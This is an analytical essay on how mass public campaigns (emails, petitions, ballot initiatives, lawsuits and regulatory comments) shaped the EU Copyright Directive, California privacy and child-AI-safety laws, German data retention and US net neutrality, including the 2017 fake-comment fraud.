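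| March 26, 2019 | The final text | 348 | 274 | 36 |

Fortune (2018) reported the July vote as a success for the campaign. But Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects mandate on copyright* adds that 124 members were absent, and quotes an observer who thought the Polish MEPs, who all voted no, had decided the outcome.

Supporters changed the text over the summer. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament adopts its position on digital copyright rules*, the September version exempted small platforms, left out Wikipedia and the software site GitHub, allowed links with "individual words" of description, and required platforms to have staff rather than algorithms handle complaints about wrongful removals. The text received 160 more votes in September than in July. At least 36 of those must have come from members who had opposed the July mandate or abstained, even if every member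 absent in July voted yes in September.

Opposition outside the Parliament kept growing while MEPs negotiated with the governments. In October 2018 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, urged its video creators to speak out against Article 13. A Change.org petition reached about five million signatures by March 2019. The German Wikipedia blocked access to its articles on March 21, and two days later protesters marched across Germany, with about 40,000 in Munich according to police.

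By then the Parliament and the governments had agreed on a final text, and the remaining hope was to cut one article. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, moved that MEPs vote on amendments before voting on the whole directive. The motion failed by five votes. Thirteen members then said they had voted the wrong way. CREATe, a copyright research center in Glasgow, attributes the errors to a last-minute change in the voting order in *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote*. According to The Week's *Thirteen European Parliament members accidentally voted the wrong way*, ten had meant to vote for the motion, two had approved it by accident and one had meant to abstain. With those corrections the motion would have passed by ten to twelve votes. Agence Europe's *Clarification on holding of vote in European Parliament that approved copyright reform* (2019) explains that members may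 correct the record, but the result stands.

The thirteen mistaken votes did not necessarily save Article 13. A successful motion would only have led to a further vote on deleting the article, and some who wanted that vote may have planned to keep the article. If the deletion had passed, the governments would have had to consider the altered text with European elections two months away.

### The charge that the emails came from bots

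In June 2018, before the first full vote on the Copyright Directive, Voss and other MEPs who supported it emailed their colleagues, urging them not to give in to "spam campaigns and misinformation funded by the US tech giants," according to CREATe's *MEP's email claims that Copyright Directive criticisms are "factually incorrect"* (2018).

Volker Rieck, the managing director of an anti-piracy company, made the case in most detail in *Article 13* (Rieck 2018). He wrote that some MEPs reported receiving 60,000 emails and that the total appeared to be six million. Almost all had the same wording and formatting, and many came from the same sender. A very large number came from one domain with no content, registered to an English company whose majority owner traded in domain names. Rieck contrasted this with a protest in Berlin on June 24 that drew about 150 people.

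Other counts were far lower. Voss received more than 17,000 emails, according to a source quoted in Electron Libre's *Copyright Directive*. The office of Max Andersson, a Green MEP, estimated that it received just over 3,000 from May to September. Six million emails would average about 8,000 for each of the 751 MEPs, so 60,000 can't have been typical. The total is also a poor guide to how many people took part, because 8,000 people could have produced all six million emails if a tool sent each person's message to every MEP.

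Identical wording is normal for template messages, so it can't show whether a person or a program initiated them. The shared sender and the empty domain are more suspicious, but a web tool that delivers mail for its users could leave the same traces. Showing that the senders were invented would have required contacting a sample of them, and Rieck reported no such check. The evidence establishes that software delivered a great deal of nearly identical mail, but not that the people behind it were fake, as they were in some of the American comment campaigns discussed later.

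There is better evidence of a link to Google. In *Copyright Directive Opponents Getting Band Back Together, Announce European Tour*, Rieck used the EU's lobbying register to show that Google belonged to the trade association CCIA, and named CCIA as a main funder of the coalition behind SaveYourInternet. Google also openly opposed Article 13. Company money therefore probably helped pay for the tools, but that does not explain why people used them.

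Opponents answered that the other side had lobbied harder. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks business lobbying, counted 765 meetings on copyright between lobbyists and the Commission since November 2014. The recording industry's federation had the most, with 37, while Google ranked seventh. Techdirt's *Legacy Copyright Industries Lobbying Hard For EU Copyright Directive* (2018) used the figures to argue that the copyright industries had dominated the lobbying while blaming Google for all the opposition. The figures undercut the picture of artists overwhelmed by Silicon Valley, but they measure access to the Commission and don't show who wrote to MEPs.

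The organizers also changed their methods. CopyBuzz, a site opposed to the article, defended easy tools, arguing that official consultations favored insiders, but urged people to write in their own words so MEPs would have to take them seriously. Felix Reda, the German Pirate Party MEP who led the opposition and was then known as Julia, also asked supporters to write personally. When EDRi (2019) relaunched SaveYourInternet in February, its main tool let voters call MEPs for free and ask them to pledge to reject upload filters. The campaign told voters to consider the answers when they voted in May. A month after the relaunch, marchers in Germany carried signs saying they were not bots.

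### Why the results differed

One popular explanation is that the emails backfired. Helga Trüpel, a German Green who supported the directive, said after the September vote that colleagues were "totally pissed off" after weeks of deleting emails, even though at most 800 people had protested the previous Sunday (quoted in The Trichordist's *Totally Pissed Off By Big Tech Spam* (2018)). Other offices also resented the mail. An aide to a Portuguese MEP who supported both articles told Corporate Europe Observatory that the office was receiving thousands of messages a day.

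This explanation for the defeat doesn't fit the dates well. The flood of mail came before the July vote, which the opponents won, and Rieck blamed it for that result. The Parliament had also taken mass mail seriously in 2012, when it cited emails and a petition that took seconds to sign as evidence of public concern. Later pressure seems to have helped the opponents. The EPP's version of Article 13 had a majority of 69 in September, but in March a motion that could have led to the article's deletion failed by only five votes. The comparison is rough because the votes were on different questions and the text had changed, but the Parliament doesn't seem to have stopped listening to the public.

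The order of events probably hurt the campaign against the Copyright Directive more than the emails themselves did. In 2012, crowds protested in Warsaw before the messages arrived, so MEPs could see that real people were sending them. In 2018 the messages arrived while the streets were still nearly empty, which made it easy to believe that bots had sent them. By the time large crowds appeared in Germany, the governments and the Parliament's negotiators had already reached a deal.

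The directive's supporters were also much better organized in public. Authors' societies had backed ACTA, but mostly by letter. In 2018 Paul McCartney spoke up for the directive, and a coalition called Europe For Creators mailed MEPs blank CDs and condoms with slogans about tech giants. News agencies sent a mock newspaper whose front page showed a reporter under sniper fire in Syria, with an appeal to keep Article 11. Europe For Creators had its own transparency problem, since its pamphlets did not say that the royalty-collecting societies' lobby ran it. The appeals still gave MEPs a popular reason to vote yes. They could see themselves as defending European artists against American companies, rather than choosing between the public and an industry. Salience was high again, but the pattern Dür and Mateo found in 2012 did not hold because business had learned to campaign in public.

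The third difference is procedural. The Parliament could only accept or reject ACTA, because other countries had already settled the text, so MEPs who disliked one chapter had to reject the whole treaty. Doing so had little downside, because European law would stay as it was. IP-Watch's *ACTA Debated At WTO; Petitions And Letters Fly In Brussels* (2012) reported that the federation of authors' societies had itself told the Parliament that ACTA would help Europe "without changing EU law."

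MEPs could amend the directive, so supporters could answer objections one at a time. Crespy and Parks describe amendment as an opportunity for protesters, and opponents of a 2004 proposal to liberalize services across the EU did win major changes after two years of mobilization. The copyright campaigners won changes too, including protection for parody and memes and the exclusion of Wikipedia. But each concession gave wavering members a reason to support the rest. After the Regner motion failed, MEPs who objected only to Article 13 could reject it only by voting down the whole directive. Communia's *The new Copyright Directive is a lost opportunity for Europe* (2019) illustrates the difficulty. The association, which promotes the public domain, had wanted to delete Article 13 and keep the rest of the directive.

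Two cases are too few to establish how much each factor mattered, and the cases also differed in other ways. ACTA gave MEPs a chance to assert a new power against a secretive Commission, whereas in 2019 they voted on a text their own negotiators had helped write. Of the proposed explanations, the ability to amend and the visible support from creators fit the sequence of votes best, while the supposed backlash against email fits it worst.

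### Article 17 in practice

National governments approved the directive in April 2019, and Article 13 became Article 17 in the final numbering. A platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made best efforts to get a license and to block the works that owners have identified to it. It must also remove infringing files quickly when owners report them and try to keep them from being uploaded again. Small platforms lost the full exemption they had in the September text, but services less than three years old with annual turnover under €10 million have lighter duties.

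Poland challenged the directive at the EU's Court of Justice in May 2019, arguing that the duty to block works in advance violated freedom of expression. The court dismissed the case on April 26, 2022, but agreed with the campaigners that platforms with very large numbers of uploads would in practice have to use automatic filtering, which supporters had long disputed. Rieck had complained that the directive did not mention upload filters. The judges also found that this filtering restricts freedom of expression.

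The judges upheld the article because of its safeguards. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with EU law. Copyright owners must supply the information that platforms need to find their works, and platforms don't have to block an upload if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Users must also have a way to complain.

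Member states had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Germany, where the marches had been largest, addressed some of the protesters' concerns in its version. Since August 2021, German law has presumed that certain short extracts, such as up to 15 seconds of video or audio or 160 characters of text, are lawful when a user combines them with other material. A platform generally has to leave such a post up while it handles a copyright owner's complaint. Poland was the last country to adopt the directive, in 2024.

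## Data-protection campaigns: signatures that became laws or lawsuits

About five million people signed the petition against the EU's Copyright Directive, but no official had to act on it. Signatures have more effect when the law specifies what happens once enough people sign. In California in 2018, 365,880 valid signatures were enough to put a proposed law on the ballot, and the threat of such a vote led legislators to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in about a week. In Germany, more than 34,000 people joined a complaint against a surveillance law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down.

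### A ballot measure as a bargaining chip

California lets citizens propose a law by petition. A sponsor files the text with the attorney general, then has 180 days to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If a majority of voters then approve the measure, it becomes law. Unlike an ordinary bill, it doesn't have to pass committees or floor votes, and the governor can't veto it.

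Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, proposed a California privacy law through a ballot initiative. It would have let people find out what personal information a company had collected about them and tell the company to stop selling it. Bollag (2018), in *Backers of data privacy measure submit signatures for ballot*, reported that the campaign submitted 625,000 signatures on May 3, while Google, AT&T and other companies were paying for an opposition campaign. Facebook had stopped contributing to the opposition, according to Californians for Consumer Privacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Clears Major Hurdle* (2018). Facebook had recently admitted that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on up to 87 million of its users.

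California doesn't accept online signatures for initiatives, so the internet could help publicize the measure, but supporters had to sign on paper. Campaign finance reports don't show how many signatures came from paid circulators rather than volunteers, but the budget suggests that paid circulators collected most of them. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)* puts the campaign's fundraising at $3.05 million by June 28, with 98.4% of it from Mactaggart. *Real estate mogul champions California privacy measure as tech battle brews* (Swift, 2018) gives a slightly higher figure of $3.3 million for his personal spending. If the whole $3.05 million had been spent on signatures, each would have cost a little under $5. Opponents raised $2.15 million, including $200,000 each from several companies.

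County officials first check a random sample of the signatures. Government Technology reported that 637,000 had been submitted and that the measure would qualify right away if the sample pointed to at least 402,468 valid ones, or 110% of the requirement. A result between 95% and 110% would have forced the counties to check every signature. Mactaggart's large surplus therefore saved time, which mattered because the measure became eligible only on June 25, three days before the June 28 ballot deadline.

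Sponsors may withdraw an initiative until the state certifies it for the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State's (2018) notice on the measure. Mactaggart therefore had only a few days when he could be sure of a place on the ballot and still offer to give it up. His campaign, expecting to qualify, had already announced on June 21 that he would withdraw if lawmakers and Governor Jerry Brown enacted a similar law by the deadline, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

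Lawmakers put the new text into an older bill, AB 375. Sumagaysay (2018) reports in *Privacy in California* that a committee approved it the day after the initiative qualified. On June 28 both houses passed it unanimously, and Brown signed it. The legislature finished a few hours before the deadline, according to IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*. Mactaggart then withdrew his measure.

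Few technology campaigns have such clear evidence of cause and effect. The offer was public and had a deadline, and the legislature met its terms on the last possible day. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that lawmakers liked the policy, since voting no would have meant choosing the initiative instead.

### Why lawmakers and companies preferred a statute

If the legislature had refused, voters would have voted on a fixed text. Nobody can amend an initiative once supporters are collecting signatures, so companies could only try to defeat it entirely. Their lobbyists could negotiate changes to a bill, though they had only a week.

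Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that the California legislature can't change a voter-approved initiative without going back to the voters, unless the initiative itself allows it. A majority of lawmakers can change an ordinary statute at any time. This appealed to lawmakers who expected to find mistakes in a rushed law and to companies that expected to lobby for exemptions. The CCPA would not take effect until January 2020, which gave both groups 18 months to seek changes. The legislature passed the first amendments in September 2018.

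Mactaggart's initiative would have let consumers sue companies for violations in general, but the CCPA allows private suits only over certain data breaches and leaves most other enforcement to the state. This change greatly reduced the companies' likely legal costs.

The companies would also have had to spend the summer and fall persuading voters to reject control over the sale of their own data, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Even if they had outspent Mactaggart many times over, they could have lost.

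Mactaggart gave up some of what he wanted, particularly the right to sue, but he no longer had to win an election against some of the richest companies in the world. He could also go back to the ballot if lawmakers weakened the CCPA.

He did so after industry groups spent 2019 lobbying for changes. Orrick's *Privacy initiative makes California ballot* (2020) reports that his second initiative qualified in June 2020 with more than the 623,212 valid signatures it needed. The requirement had risen by 70% in two years because many more people had voted in the 2018 race for governor. About 56% of voters approved the measure, Proposition 24, in November 2020.

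Proposition 24 added rights to have a company correct inaccurate information and to limit its use of sensitive data, such as health records and precise location. It extended the right to opt out of data sales to cover data sharing for targeted advertising, and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce the rules. The legislature can amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose. Lawmakers had passed the CCPA in 2018 partly to avoid that kind of restriction.

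Some civil-liberties groups campaigned against Proposition 24. One objection from the ACLU of Northern California was that the measure let businesses charge more to people who protected their data. A signature campaign run by one sponsor gives other groups little say in the text, a complaint that came up again in the fight over children and AI.

### The German complaint against data retention

In Germany, campaigners went to court instead. A 2006 EU directive required member states to make telecom companies store records of their customers' communications, and on November 9, 2007, the German parliament passed a law to carry it out. Companies had to keep data on everyone's phone calls, emails, internet connections and mobile phone locations for six months in case the police wanted it. The German privacy network Arbeitskreis Vorratsdatenspeicherung (AK Vorrat) filed a constitutional complaint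 on December 31, the day before the law took effect, according to its *Class-action law suit against data retention*.

Anyone in Germany can bring such a complaint if they believe the state has violated their basic rights, and the court normally charges no fee. AK Vorrat recruited complainants online, and each gave a lawyer written authority to act for them. This took more effort than signing a petition, but the organizers did not have to pay people to collect signatures. They counted more than 34,000 complainants. Hunton's *German Federal Constitutional Court Declares Implementation of Data Retention Directive Unconstitutional* (2010) calls the case the largest mass claim in German history. Politicians from the Free Democrats and the Greens also brought complaints. One complainant, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, had become Germany's justice minister by the time of the judgment (IAPP,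 2010).

In March and November 2008, the German Federal Constitutional Court issued temporary orders limiting when companies could pass stored data to the authorities, according to its *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional*. In its final ruling on March 2, 2010, it declared the main provisions void because they violated the constitutional privacy of telecommunications (Schweda's *Federal Constitutional Court Finds Data Retention Unconstitutional* (2010)). Companies had to delete the data they had stored.

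The judgment was narrower than many of the complainants wanted. The judges called data retention an especially grave intrusion and found that the law neither kept the data secure enough nor defined clearly enough what the authorities could use it for. But they did not rule out retention under stricter safeguards. *Pitting Karlsruhe Against Luxembourg* explains that they also avoided a confrontation with the EU's top court by leaving the EU directive alone. AK Vorrat understood that parliament could try again. Its press release, reproduced in Digital Rights Ireland's *Press Release on German Data Retention Decision* (2010), announced a Europe-wide campaign against the directive and cited a poll in which 69.3% of Germans opposed data retention.

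It is hard to say what the 34,000 complainants added. In California, the number of signatures decides whether a measure reaches the ballot, but one complainant with a good case can be enough for the court in Karlsruhe. The judges ruled on the law's safeguards, which were the same however many people sued. Having so many complainants probably did help by attracting news coverage and showing politicians that voters cared about the issue.

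The EU's top court struck down the data retention directive in 2014, in a case brought by Digital Rights Ireland and thousands of Austrians, among others. Germany's parliament tried again in 2015 with a shorter retention requirement, but the country's courts and regulator blocked its enforcement, and the EU court ruled against it in 2022. The complainants' victory has held for well over a decade, though they had to keep defending it. In 2025 a new governing coalition agreed to bring back a three-month requirement limited to IP addresses.

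### The EU's digital omnibus

The campaign against the "digital omnibus" has no legal trigger of this kind. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025 to amend several laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act. It said the changes would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). The proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data and made it easier for companies to train AI on people's data without their consent.

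The week before the announcement, after drafts had leaked, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions signed a joint statement against the plan, though nobody was obliged to respond.

Campaigners have also built tools aimed at individual MEPs. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores them on the more than 1,000 amendments they have proposed and lets visitors search by country and party. The Greens' amendments get a combined score of +17 and the Social Democrats' +12. These scores reflect the advocacy site's own reading of each amendment. The site has a separate ranking for amendments that it considers violations of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which could become grounds for a court challenge if the changes pass.

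In early October 2026, EU governments were close to a deal that included what campaigners called a blanket permission for AI training (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The governments settled their position on October 21 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the result as opening up personal data for AI training at the expense of privacy.

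Opponents therefore won on one major point and lost on another. The outcome on the definition can't be credited to the letters alone, since Europe's data-protection authorities had also objected to changing it.

As of December 2026, the data-protection changes are still a proposal, and the Parliament and the national governments have to agree on a text. In October, the Parliament's political groups disagreed widely. In November, the European Trade Union Institute published a study concluding that the changes would weaken workers' rights over their data, which Uber drivers, for example, have used in disputes with the company (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Separate changes to the EU's AI rules moved much faster, and the governments gave them final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

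### Rival measures on children and AI

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy nonprofit, had backed the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom signed a weaker bill by Senator Steve Padilla that required companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users expressed suicidal thoughts and to tell people every three hours that they were talking to AI.

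Common Sense Media then took the issue to the ballot, as Mactaggart had done. Its initiative included bans on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation and on student smartphones in schools. On December 5, OpenAI filed a competing initiative that, CalMatters (2026) reported, largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. Under a clause in each measure, the one with more votes would cancel the other.

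A company can defend itself against a child-safety initiative by backing a weaker rival, without having to argue against child safety. Voters who want to protect children may vote for both measures, and if the weaker one gets more votes, it cancels the stronger one.

On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced that they were merging their proposals. Their joint Parents & Kids Safe AI Act would have required chatbot developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop their systems from encouraging emotional dependence in children. It left out the smartphone ban and the ban on sexually explicit chatbots. It also replaced families' right to sue with enforcement by the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). CalMatters described the measure as a constitutional amendment that needed 874,641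 signatures, but Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* lists it as an ordinary statute needing 546,651.

Other child-safety groups were unhappy that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone. Two of them, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from stronger protections in existing law and that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress. John Bennett, who runs CITED, pointed out that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure later. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said sponsors usually start with an initiative that is "extremely strong" and use it to bargain with the legislature. Common Sense Media had compromised with OpenAI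 first, leaving it less to bargain with. Its founder, Jim Steyer, said he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted.

By February 12, OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the initiative, according to a joint statement from the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026). A month later, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely. The coalition objected that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides should not write the rules for its own product.

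The campaign then moved to the legislature through the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI had pledged $10 million and was the coalition's only funder, but some of the child-safety organizations that joined didn't know this, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which cited an investigation by The San Francisco Standard. At least two left when they found out. The organizations were real, but the coalition had recruited them without making its sponsor clear.

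Padilla and two members of the state Assembly, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, introduced a new bill, SB 1119, and Common Sense Media praised it in March. The legislature passed it on August 31. According to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to reach Newsom the week before to influence the bill. Newsom signed the bill on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him.

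California's "Adam's Law" requires age checks, parental controls and crisis support. It makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm or isolating users from their families. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors and eventually supported it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic won an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

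The evidence that a ballot threat caused the law is much weaker here than in 2018, although a statute followed the threat in both cases. OpenAI had dropped the initiative more than six months before the vote, and no deadline was forcing lawmakers to act. The lawsuits and public concern about teenage suicides also gave them other reasons to legislate. The initiatives probably helped keep the subject on the agenda after Newsom's veto, and the opposition to the merged measure left the legislature free to write a law with stronger liability.

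### Who can pay for signatures

One objection is that a ballot threat is available mainly to rich people and companies. Filing an initiative in California costs $2,000, but qualifying one costs millions. In 2018 Mactaggart turned in about 1.7 signatures for every valid one he needed. The same margin in 2026 would take more than 930,000 signatures, which would cost about $4.6 million at less than $5 each, and circulators now charge considerably more than they did in 2018.

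Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident with no campaign experience, used chatbots for legal help in writing two initiatives that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* shows that the state cleared one of them for signature gathering on February 5, 2026, and that he withdrew it three weeks later. Oldham said OpenAI had pressured him after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026).

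Companies have used the same process to get laws they wanted. In 2020, companies including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from having to treat their drivers as employees. Lawmakers need a seven-eighths vote to amend it. The soft-drink industry used the same deadline as Mactaggart to get the legislature to ban new local soda taxes until 2031. In exchange, on the day the CCPA passed, the industry withdrew an initiative that would have made it harder for cities to raise taxes.

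A sponsor needs a popular proposal as well as money for the threat of a ballot measure to work. In 2022, gambling companies spent about $170 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalized online sports betting, and 82% of voters rejected it. OpenAI could easily have paid for signatures in 2026 but gave up when child-safety groups opposed it. Mactaggart's $3 million achieved so much because his opponents believed the public agreed with him.

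The objection is strongest against treating these initiatives as spontaneous popular movements. Hundreds of thousands of people signed Mactaggart's petition, but he paid for nearly all of the campaign and decided on what terms to drop it. A large online following would help recruit volunteers, who can reduce the cost, but they would still have to collect hundreds of thousands of handwritten signatures in six months.

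People without a wealthy backer could bring the German constitutional complaint because the court charged no fee and didn't require a minimum number of names. But this kind of complaint is much better suited to striking down a law than to getting a new one passed.

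## Comments to regulators: net neutrality and Southern California's appliance rules

Regulators don't have to change a rule however many comments they receive, whereas enough valid signatures will put a measure on California's ballot. Campaigns still send millions of comments because journalists report the totals and the officials who decide often answer to politicians or are politicians themselves. In the largest American case, over net neutrality, investigators later found that nearly 18 million of about 22 million comments were fake. In a 2025 fight over gas appliance rules in Southern California, opponents sent more than 20,000 emails. Staff tried to check them, but too few people replied to establish how many were genuine.

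### What a regulator has to do

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US federal agencies must take comments and answer the significant ones. When people harmed by a rule sue, judges ask whether Congress gave the agency the power to make it, and whether the agency's reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious." The Supreme Court explained in a 1983 case about car safety that, to meet this standard, an agency must examine the relevant evidence, deal with the important aspects of the problem, and give reasons that connect the evidence to its choice.

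An agency can't lose in court just because most commenters disagreed with it. People choose whether to comment, so counting comments would favor whoever had the longest mailing list. Congress also tells agencies which factors to consider, such as public health or competition, and popularity is rarely one of them.

State and local procedures vary. In California, state agencies must accept statements from any interested person, and local boards must let the public speak at regular meetings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Many local boards consist of elected politicians, who may worry about receiving many comments for reasons unrelated to the legal record.

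### The 2014 campaign and the 2015 rules

The American net neutrality dispute is about how to classify broadband. If it is a "telecommunications service," the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate internet providers much like telephone companies, which have to treat customers equally. If it is an "information service," the FCC has far less power. The commission has five members, at most three from any one party, and the president picks the chair.

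In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules because they imposed telephone-style duties on companies that the FCC had classified as information services. In May, Tom Wheeler, the FCC's Democratic chairman, proposed new rules that would have let broadband providers charge websites for faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms. Campaigners wanted the FCC to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service and ban such deals.

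On June 1 the comedian John Oliver devoted most of an episode of his HBO show to net neutrality and asked viewers to comment. The traffic strained the FCC's website. On September 10, Fight for the Future, Demand Progress and other groups held Internet Slowdown Day, when sites including Netflix, Etsy and Kickstarter displayed a spinning loading icon. The organizers claimed the protest generated more than 2 million emails and 300,000 calls to Congress.

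The FCC received nearly four million comments. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, sorted them with software. In the first round, fewer than 1% clearly opposed net neutrality. In the second, about 60% did, and almost all of those were form letters from one conservative group, American Commitment.

President Obama publicly asked for reclassification in November. On February 26, 2015, the FCC voted 3–2, along party lines, to reclassify broadband and to ban blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes. An appeals court upheld the rules in 2016. Indian campaigners directed a similar email drive at their telecom regulator in 2015.

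The FCC clearly did not treat the docket as a vote, since it adopted strong rules after a second round of comments that mostly opposed them. The campaign probably still mattered, because the same three Democrats who had opened the docket with a weak proposal went on to adopt strong rules. Obama's statement put more direct pressure on the FCC, and he may have needed little persuading, as he had supported net neutrality since his first presidential campaign. But he spoke up after months in which an obscure question of telecom law had become a national story. Nobody has separated the effect of the campaign from the effect of his statement.

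### The 2017 repeal

Donald Trump made Ajit Pai chairman of the FCC in January 2017. Pai, a Republican commissioner who had voted against the 2015 rules, proposed to undo the reclassification. Oliver made a second appeal in May, and the comment site failed again. The FCC blamed a cyberattack, but its inspector general concluded in 2018 that Oliver's viewers had caused the surge in traffic.

By the end of August the docket held about 22 million comments. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% were unique and that the seven most common texts made up 38% of the total. People began to find comments under their own names that they had never written. In December, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said that up to two million comments had misused real identities, and he asked the FCC to delay its vote. The FCC voted 3–2 on December 14 to repeal the rules.

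The FCC said in its written decision that it does not make policy by counting the comments on each side. This is legally correct, and it made the fake comments almost irrelevant in law, but it also let the commission's majority set aside the genuine ones. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, isolated about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal. People who write their own comments don't represent the public as a whole, but a University of Maryland survey that December, which gave people arguments from both sides, also found 83% opposed.

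In October 2019 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., let most of the repeal stand but ordered the FCC to reconsider three matters it had handled inadequately, including the effect on public safety. Santa Clara County in California and other commenters had warned that emergency services depend on broadband that providers might slow down. These few filings had more effect in court than millions of messages of general support for net neutrality. In 2020, however, the FCC reconsidered the three matters and kept the repeal.

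Campaigners also turned to Congress. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to cancel the repeal, but House leaders never held a vote.

### Where the 18 million fake comments came from

Letitia James, Schneiderman's elected successor, published the results of the New York investigation in May 2021 under the title *Fake Comments*. Her office traced nearly all the fakes to three sources:

| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
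|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for a broadband industry campaign | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people, without consent |
| One college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| One or more unidentified sources | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented |

The largest operation began with Broadband for America, a group funded by major internet providers. Its organizers wanted to give Pai political cover for the repeal, and they knew most of the public disagreed with them. The campaign spent $4.2 million on comments to the FCC and about half a million letters to Congress, or less than 50 cents per comment or letter.

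The money passed through several layers of contractors to "lead generators," companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These companies were supposed to offer people gift cards or sweepstakes entries online and ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of them made up people's consent instead. One copied names and addresses that it said it had collected months earlier for other purposes. Another used records that hackers had stolen and dumped online. The investigators found that the people running the campaign had ignored warning signs, but did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud.

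The student, a 19-year-old studying computer science in California, worked alone. The names and street addresses came from a website that generates fictional identities, the email addresses came from disposable accounts, and a program filed the comments.

By 2023 six lead generators had paid New York a total of about $5 million in penalties. Other press accounts stressed signs of foreign involvement. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a partial copy of a Fast Company article, mentions half a million comments with Russian email addresses. A Russian domain doesn't show where the user lives, and a name generator can produce such an address as easily as any other.

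Fake comments against the repeal outnumbered fake comments in favor, 9.3 million to 8.5 million, but the repeal still went through, so the number of fake comments can't have decided the outcome. They did make it easy to dismiss the whole docket, including the roughly four million comments that investigators did not identify as fake.

The two methods also call for different defenses. A simple check often exposes invented people, because nobody lives at the address or answers the email. A comment with a real person's name and correct address will pass that check, so someone has to contact that person to discover the forgery.

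### Restoration in 2024, defeat in 2025

Under President Biden the FCC regained a Democratic majority and restored the 2015 approach on April 25, 2024, again by 3–2. Providers sued. That June, in a case about fishing boats, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. On January 2, 2025, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati interpreted the communications law without deferring to the FCC, held that broadband is an information service, and struck down the restored rules. That August, advocacy groups decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

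The FCC reversed itself three times in ten years, each time on a party-line vote. Which party held the majority predicted the results far better than the comments did. Judges then settled what the statute meant, a question that public support could not affect.

California's net neutrality law, passed in 2018, has lasted longer than any federal rules since then. The 2019 ruling threw out the FCC's attempt to forbid all such state laws, and in 2022 another appeals court refused to block California's.

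### Gas appliances in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On June 6, 2025, its board voted on two rules covering gas furnaces and gas water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. The rules would have encouraged manufacturers to raise electric models to 30% of their sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas unit sold, Canary Media reported. People could still have bought gas appliances. Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards* quotes the district's estimate that the rules would have prevented 2,490 early deaths and brought $25.43 billion in health benefits.

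The board rejected them 7–5 and sent them back to a committee.

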